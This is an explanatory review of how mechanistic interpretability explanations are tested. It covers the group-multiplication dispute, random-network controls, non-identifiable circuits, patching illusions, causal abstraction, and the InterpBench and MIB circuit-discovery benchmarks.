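Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. It is possible to assign each shuffle a matrix ρ so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In the simplest case the matrix is a single number, +1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd one. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

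score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels a and b. That leaves the matrix for "change nothing", which has the largest possible sum.

The evidence looked strong. Two sets of these matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the activations corresponding to the product of the larger matrices, the network did worse than random guessing. They found the same pattern in two types of network and seven groups.

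In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and concluded that the networks work by elimination. Suppose a neuron tracks whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 5. Card 1 ends up there only if those two places are the same. The neuron gives each place a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts one place's number from the other's. If the result isn't zero, the places differ, so the network can rule out every answer with card 1 in place 5. Together, the 25 combinations of card and place identify the answer. The set of all shuffles that put a given card in a given place is an example of a coset.

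Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They argued that their coset account fitted most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence equally well. They could not replicate the rest, since they found no sign that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of +1 and −1.

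Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same task and architecture and found that each earlier team had part of the explanation. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another, as turning a triangular pyramid can move its corners onto one another. For five cards, one such set has five points, one for each card. A neuron's weight for a shuffle depends only on where the shuffle moves one of the points. The weights therefore come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and are equal for all shuffles that move that point to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had noticed. Neither team had worked out precisely how the neurons combine to produce the network's output.

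To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to turn each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network faster than running every input. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed 0% for roughly half of the networks, and they claim to understand only the other half. A 0% guarantee shows that nobody has turned the explanation into a full account of the network, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because the program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

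Later mathematical work supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar network each neuron settles on a single type of matrix, with a particularly simple structure. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a similar structure and describes it as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. Both analyses replace the usual neuron with a mathematically simpler one, so they don't establish what every network in the dispute was doing.

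### What would a shared protocol have changed?

The dispute took 20 months to resolve even in part, from February 2023 to October 2024, although the networks were tiny and the mathematics was well known. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to work out why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues use the case to argue for shared auditing in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). They say the first two papers were both partly correct but could not be compared because of their experimental methods.

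A shared protocol could have required both teams to run the same measurements on the same trained networks. That would have made the failed replication easier to interpret, and researchers might have seen the two patterns in the neurons side by side much earlier. The protocol could also have kept the record clearer. Wu and colleagues argued that each paper was partly right. Seven months later, in May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, still described the second paper as refuting the first one's claim that its algorithm was universal.

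The protocol would also have needed a rule for when two explanations count as different. A similar dispute arose over networks that add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock. Researchers had found two mechanisms, one that adds angles and another that averages points on the circle. McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, so whether the networks differ depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

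But both original papers would probably have passed a protocol based on the usual tests of 2023. Both teams had removed parts of their networks and got the results they predicted. Stander and colleagues had also run a series of interventions designed to test their account. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation did not fit, the results pointed in the same direction. To decide between the explanations, the protocol would have needed a test that a wrong explanation was likely to fail.

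## How can a test tell a true explanation from a plausible one?

Both explanations of the card-shuffling networks were convincing, but neither was complete. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does. If the zebra classifier relied on the grass behind the animal, a heat map that highlighted the stripes would be plausible but unfaithful.

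Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is harmful and that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness separately. Asking people whether a heat map looks right measures only its plausibility, since they can't see what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, and noticed that papers tended to treat it as a yes-or-no property and then show that some method lacked it. They preferred to speak of degrees of faithfulness, which makes sense because any explanation much shorter than the model has to leave something out. Madsen and colleagues add that people who build interpretable models and people who explain finished ones have both taken faithfulness for granted.

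### Three tests for heat maps

Nobody has a list of the pixels that a real image model uses, so researchers can't check a heat map against the right answer. Instead, they test what would follow if the heat map were correct.

The simplest test deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest. A researcher blanks out the top 10%, runs the model again and records the zebra score, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than it does when the researcher deletes random pixels. The test measures how much the trained model's output depends on the highlighted pixels. However, a photograph with a large grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall even if the model never relied on what was in the hole.

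Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They blanked out the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest in every training and test image, then trained a new model from scratch. Because the new model has seen blank patches during training, a drop in its accuracy probably means that the missing pixels contained information it couldn't find elsewhere. Many popular attribution methods were no better than random choice at finding such pixels.

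But retraining measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, and the heat map was supposed to explain the old model. Suppose the old model uses only the stripes on the zebra's flank, not those on its legs. A faithful map highlights the flank. If the flank is blanked out, the new model can learn to use the legs instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map fails the test.

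A third test changes the model and compares explanations of the same picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps from before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. Some methods still produced sensible-looking maps. An edge detector would do the same, because it finds the outlines in a picture without using the network. The test can only disqualify a method, because a map that changes must depend on the weights somehow but could still be wrong.

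Three hypothetical heat maps show how a method can pass one test and fail another:

| Heat map | Deletion | Retraining | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful map of the model that looks only at the flank | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Outlines from an edge detector, for a model that relies on stripes | May pass | May pass | Fails |
| Random speckles computed from the model's weights | Fails | Fails | Passes |

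Reporting only the random-weights test could make the speckles look like a sound explanation, and reporting only the deletion test could do the same for the edge detector.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted what was in the photographs. A scanner measures many places at once. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, about one in 20 will, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

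*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the story into a general check. It recommends that researchers run their full analysis on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism they are looking for, and see whether they still get an explanation. For neural networks, the obvious choice is a network with random weights. The paper lists reports of false explanations from feature attribution, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, and adds its own experiments on probes.

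The first experiment used BERT, an early language model. Probes on each layer learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences, and every layer clearly beat random guessing. The experiment then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of the 100 random networks had matched the trained one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. No layer of the trained BERT scored significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers seemed to score higher.

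A probe can predict a review's sentiment well from the activations of a network with random weights, because such a network transforms the text without erasing the information in it. A review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and the probe learns the difference. Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

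The trained models did better in the other experiments. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple guess. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word representations, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was far too large to be chance. The model had learned something about geography, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

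Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with copies that had random weights, and drew 100 features from each SAE. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words that activated it had been marked correctly. In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, especially the larger models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

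The descriptions of the random networks' features were often accurate. Many of these features responded to one or a few particular words. Such a pattern is easy to describe and check, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. So the SAEs had found something different in the trained networks, which the usual score did not reflect.

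Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. They cite earlier studies of chess-playing models and single-layer language models in which trained networks beat random ones. The result of the comparison depends on the model and the data, so it is worth running each time.

### One network, several correct circuits

Interventions should do better than probes because they test what causes the output, but an output can have more than one sufficient cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The usual test of a circuit switches off everything outside it and checks whether the output stays the same.

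| Proposed circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Matches the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

One researcher could report that A is responsible, another could report that B is, and both would get a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because A and B are the same size. Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well.

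A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation "B alone" wrongly predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 refutes "A alone" in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches both results.

This experiment is easy to devise with two units. In a large network, the routes that matter can vary with the input, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate them. Researchers have seen signs of this problem in language models, where removing a component sometimes changes little because other components compensate.

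In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how severe this problem can be. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit.

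A search of the network found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations, meaning ways to assign a logical step such as "and" or "or" to every neuron. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

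As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not remove the problem.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, a difference some users wouldn't care about. The networks are also very small. A larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but it was still far smaller than a modern language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why.

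### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

The circuits in the last examples were all real routes through the network, but an intervention can also succeed by using a route that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found this problem in subspace patching (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023), where researchers pick a direction in a model's activations and replace its value with the value from a run on another input. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction stores the information they were looking for.

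A network with three units is enough to show what can go wrong. It takes a number x and returns it unchanged. The first and third units copy x, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. Suppose a researcher patches the direction in which the first two units increase equally. This sets the sum of those units to its value from another run and leaves their difference unchanged.

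| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But x normally reaches the output through the third unit, which the patch did not touch. The patch used information from a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate one that is normally inactive. Patching each unit separately reveals the mistake, because only patching the third changes the output to 5.

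Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Much of their paper is about the extra evidence a researcher needs before trusting subspace patching, but they do not conclude that the method is useless.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of Wu's arguments was that an explanation found this way is useful whatever route the intervention takes, because it still lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the goal is control, since the patch in the example does control the output. But someone who took the patch as an account of how the network works would expect the network to fail without its first two units, when it would still work perfectly.

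### Can any algorithm explain any network?

Causal abstraction is a more demanding approach because it compares a whole algorithm with the network. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, proposes which part of the network represents each variable, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Here the giver, Kristi, was named second. If the researcher replaces that value with "first", taken from another sentence, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". The researcher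 then copies the matching activations from the network's run on the other sentence into its run on this one and checks whether the network also outputs "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert back. They usually restrict this conversion, called an alignment map, to a linear function such as a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

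- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital pictures can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Each layer still contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, the map can choose activations that make the network give the required answer. Because the map is then carrying out the algorithm, we can't learn anything about the network from the match.

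Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm for the mango sentences reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a separate task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, the most complex map scored above 80% on an untrained network. A researcher who saw only the mango scores could wrongly conclude that the untrained models understood who was giving the mango to whom.

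The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability, as they should in a good test. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition for restricting the maps this way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

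Whether the restriction to linear maps is reasonable depends on how networks store information, because a linear map will miss anything stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small recurrent networks that clearly store information non-linearly, but reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a sensible but unproven default for language models.

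*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps are also too permissive, because they can link features that have no causal connection and so imitate the variable in the hypothesis. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable. For that, researchers need a stricter definition, in which each variable has a separate block of the network.

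A second reply is to test the map on unfamiliar data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Testing on unfamiliar data seems the more promising remedy because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network stores information. But it isn't sufficient either, since their maps for untrained networks had passed an ordinary test on new sentences with familiar names.

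### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose first author also led the XOR study, argues that all these failures have a common cause. Researchers usually present an explanation as something they found in the network. The paper proposes treating it as an estimate, like the result of a poll, that depends on what the researcher measured and could have turned out differently. An explanation e is then a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and its error is

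L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher chooses the questions, the measure D and the kinds of explanation to consider. The best explanation is the one with the smallest error, and the problem is identifiable if only one explanation achieves it.

Three circuits had zero error for the network with units A and B when the only question was what it outputs for each X. Adding the question "What happens if A or B is set to 1?" left only one with zero error. When the explanations can answer every question exactly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. The paper recommends using more and better-aimed interventions where a network has several routes that each suffice to produce the output, and restricting the allowed explanations where probes or SAEs could fit the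 same data in many ways. If several explanations remain, the researcher should report them all and state the uncertainty.

Many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies for one method at a time. The paper gives this as its answer to the objection that better methods would make the statistics unnecessary. People who want to find the one true algorithm they believe a network implements also need evidence that singles it out, so they can accept the proposal without giving up that belief. The statistics also matter to people who care only about usefulness, because a method can look useful on a benchmark and still do no better than it would on a random network.

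The proposal has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Beating a random network is a weak requirement, and a false explanation of a trained network could meet it. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers could at least see which questions they chose. The framework is not meant for exploratory work or for studies of what people understand. For most real networks, nobody yet knows which set of questions would rule out all but one explanation, so for now the proposal is more useful for showing that several explanations fit than for choosing between them.

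### Do researchers state what their tests assume?

Each of these tests supports a causal claim only under certain conditions. Patching, for example, reveals how a model works only if it does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive. These conditions are called identification assumptions, and economists routinely state them when they make causal claims.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions in ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probes. None had a section dedicated to them. Six partly discussed their assumptions and four did not state any. In five papers, the authors treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three more did so with some caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues,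 distinguished a good score from support for a causal claim, and both were mainly about how such tests fail.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, and the two coders again found no dedicated section. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. The search of the main text in the first ten papers is better evidence, although only one person did the coding.

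The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at least in part for 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of 30 papers used a test score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, including several of the best known, so the audit can't show how common the omission is in the field. But it does show that prominent papers have left these assumptions unstated, which is enough for Lin and Liu's argument that authors should have to disclose them. A paper's conclusion can still be true without such a section, but readers have to work out for themselves what could make it false.

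Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set a broader standard. They want claims about a model to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. The claims should also be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on different data, and predictive, so that they lead to correct expectations about new situations. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods:

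| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

"Attention" here means maps of the words or patches that a model's attention heads focus on. No family meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues assigned the ratings by judgement rather than by a scoring procedure, so another team could reasonably fill in some cells differently. Probes, for instance, get a "yes" for reproducibility, but the experiments with random networks show that an easily reproduced result can still reveal little about what a model has learned.

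In one example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. Both explanations fit all the training data, so more sentences of the same kind would not help distinguish them. A sentence about a female doctor would, because the two explanations predict different activations for it.

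## How do benchmarks score methods that locate mechanisms inside a model?

One well-chosen sentence can show whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male", but researchers can't design a special test for every claim about every model. A benchmark gives all methods the same models, tasks and scoring rule, so a method's score doesn't depend on examples its inventors picked. Methods that locate mechanisms are hard to score because researchers must first decide what the right answer is. Some benchmarks use small networks that researchers have built a known mechanism into. Others use ordinary language models and check whether the parts a method picks out reproduce the model's behaviour.

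### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Given a program that counts how often the letter x has appeared in a text, for example, it produces a network that carries out the program step by step. Researchers therefore know exactly which attention heads and MLP blocks belong to the circuit.

These networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition. A method could do well on them just by ignoring everything close to zero, which wouldn't work on an ordinary model.

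Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to provide more realistic networks whose mechanisms are still known. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They decided in advance which part of each network should carry out each step of its program. During training, they ran the program and the network on two inputs. In each, they copied the result of one step from the second run into the first, and they penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

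The swaps don't stop the network from also using parts that have no assigned step. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 in one unit could get every answer right while two spare units also influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped activations in the spare parts too, and penalised the network if its output changed. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test every time on validation data.

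A method ranks the network's connections by importance, and its score (AUROC) is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random connection outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people worked out by hand, found no clear winner between the two.

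There is some evidence that the networks are realistic for their size. Their weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinarily trained networks, and when researchers remove the parts that ACDC rejects, they respond more like ordinary networks than Tracr's do. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfection, and that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

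Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one. The small gradients in InterpBench's networks weaken this argument, because a method could fail on them for a reason that doesn't arise in ordinary models. Success is also limited evidence, because each network carries out only one program, so a method never has to separate one circuit from the many others that share a language model's parts.

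### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, moved most of the testing to ordinary language models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables, such as the digit carried in a sum. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the following tasks:

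| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | The letter beside "brown" |
| ARC | A school science question with four options | The letter of the right option |
| RAVEL (variables only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe |

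Researchers had already studied the indirect-object task (the sentences about Juana, Kristi and the mango) and the arithmetic task heavily. Mueller and colleagues added multiple choice and ARC because hardly anyone had studied them, and a method tuned on the same few tasks may not work on others. MIB uses GPT-2 Small only for the indirect-object task because the model gets almost everything wrong on the others.

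Each example is paired with a fixed second input, which Mueller and colleagues call a counterfactual input. Every intervention replaces activations with values from the model's run on that second input. Unlike setting activations to zero, this uses only values that the model really produces.

The choice of partner also determines what the test measures. Suppose the partner of the sentence in the table is the same sentence with Mary giving the apple, so that its answer is "John". The test then measures how the model chooses between the two people in the story. If the partner instead replaced one of the names with a random one, the test would measure how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which may involve different parts of the model. Two teams that used different partners could report different circuits for "the indirect-object task" and both be right. MIB prevents this by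 having everyone use the same partners, but the resulting circuits are still specific to that contrast.

Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. They can upload their circuits or variables up to twice a week, and the organisers score them. For the indirect-object task, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data. The private multiple-choice set is much weaker because it has only 50 questions, so each question is worth two percentage points of accuracy.

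### Two scores for a circuit

MIB's measure of a circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit reproduces. For a circuit C in a network N,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the partner's correct answer. To calculate m(C), the researcher replaces every signal outside the circuit with its value from the partner's run. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty circuit, where the partner's values replace everything.

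Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and the empty circuit scores "Mary" 4 points below. A circuit that puts "Mary" 2.4 points ahead has f = (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. But some parts of a model may reduce the right answer's lead, and a circuit that leaves them out could put "Mary" 5.6 points ahead. Its f would be 1.2, which means its lead for the right answer is larger than the full model's.

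Whether 1.2 is better than 0.8 depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the parts that help a model do a task and finding the parts that reproduce its behaviour, mistakes included. They also didn't want a method's score to depend on one arbitrary circuit size. MIB therefore takes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and calculates two areas:

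CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the method's circuit with a share k of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. In practice MIB measures f at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines. With only three sizes, two hypothetical methods might do as follows:

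| | f at k = 0 | f at k = 0.5 | f at k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

For method A, the CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The CMD is calculated the same way from the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.2 and 0 for both methods.

Method B is the better choice for finding the parts that help the model, but it may be less useful for explaining why the model sometimes gets the answer wrong, because its circuit may omit the parts responsible for the errors. CMD alone doesn't distinguish the two methods, and CPR alone would keep rising the more a circuit exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, for example, one of MIB's baseline methods has a CPR of 3.20, which means its circuits prefer the right name, on average, more than three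 times as strongly as the whole model does.

Both areas give most of the weight to large circuits, since half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than half of the connections. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing with 2% of the connections or fewer, and everything with 5% or more, would have a CMD of about 0.035. That is close to the best scores on the leaderboard, even though the smallest circuits are the ones a person is most likely to understand.

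### Which methods find the best circuits?

The most direct way to measure a connection's importance is to replace its signal and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between each signal's original and partner values by that signal's gradient. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient at several points between the partner and the original, much as integrated gradients does for pixels.

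Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG beat most other methods, and that a method that learns a mask over the connections also did well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03, while random circuits have a CMD of 0.75. That is the score random circuits would get if they reproduced none of the model's behavior even with half of the connections.

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a contest in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that only four teams entered, three with eight methods for circuits and one with two methods for variables. One of the circuit teams averaged the importance scores of four methods. Another estimated each connection's effect on many resamples of the training data, dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others, and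 then chose the best combination by formal optimisation. Their results on the private test set, next to EAP-IG's, were:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | CPR 1.85, CMD 0.03 | CPR 1.63, CMD 0.02 | CPR 1.16, CMD 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | CPR 2.43, CMD 0.03 | CPR 1.88, CMD 0.02 | CPR 1.19, CMD 0.04 |
| Consistent connections | CPR 1.89, CMD 0.02 | CPR 1.71, CMD 0.01 | CPR 1.04, CMD 0.08 |

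Averaging mostly improved CPR, while selecting consistent connections gave the best CMD on the indirect-object task. Arad and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no clear winner. CMD had little room to improve on the indirect-object task, and the team that used averaging submitted results for only 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task, the ones in the table.

Arad and colleagues overstate the results when they say that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. The third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits score 0.72.

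Several later results come from outside the contest. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identified one reason methods misjudge importance. An attention head divides its attention between words, and the shares always add up to 1. Suppose it gives half to each of two words that carry the same information. If a researcher suppresses one, the head's attention shifts to the other and the output doesn't change. Each word looks unimportant on its own, although suppressing both would change the output. Their method, GIM, adjusts the gradients to approximate the effect of changing several things at once, and they report the best results so far on MIB's circuit track.

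*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested another gradient-based method, RelP, on Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. However, Edin and colleagues used the public test set, while the scores for the other methods in the RelP comparison came from the original MIB paper. Neither result shows whether GIM or RelP is better. Submitting both to the private test set would be an easy way to find out.

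### Do good scores go to the right circuits?

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so CPR and CMD can't show that a method found it. As a check, MIB includes one InterpBench-style network trained to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit. On this network, a version of plain EAP that uses average activations instead of the partner's had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for the main version of EAP-IG. But the EAP version had a worse CMD than EAP-IG on 10 of the 11 combinations of ordinary models and tasks. This could be a quirk of one small network, but it is a reason not to assume that the method with the best CMD is also the best at finding the true circuit.

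Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and which gave the same answers as the model more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained language models, the one with the better score matched the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

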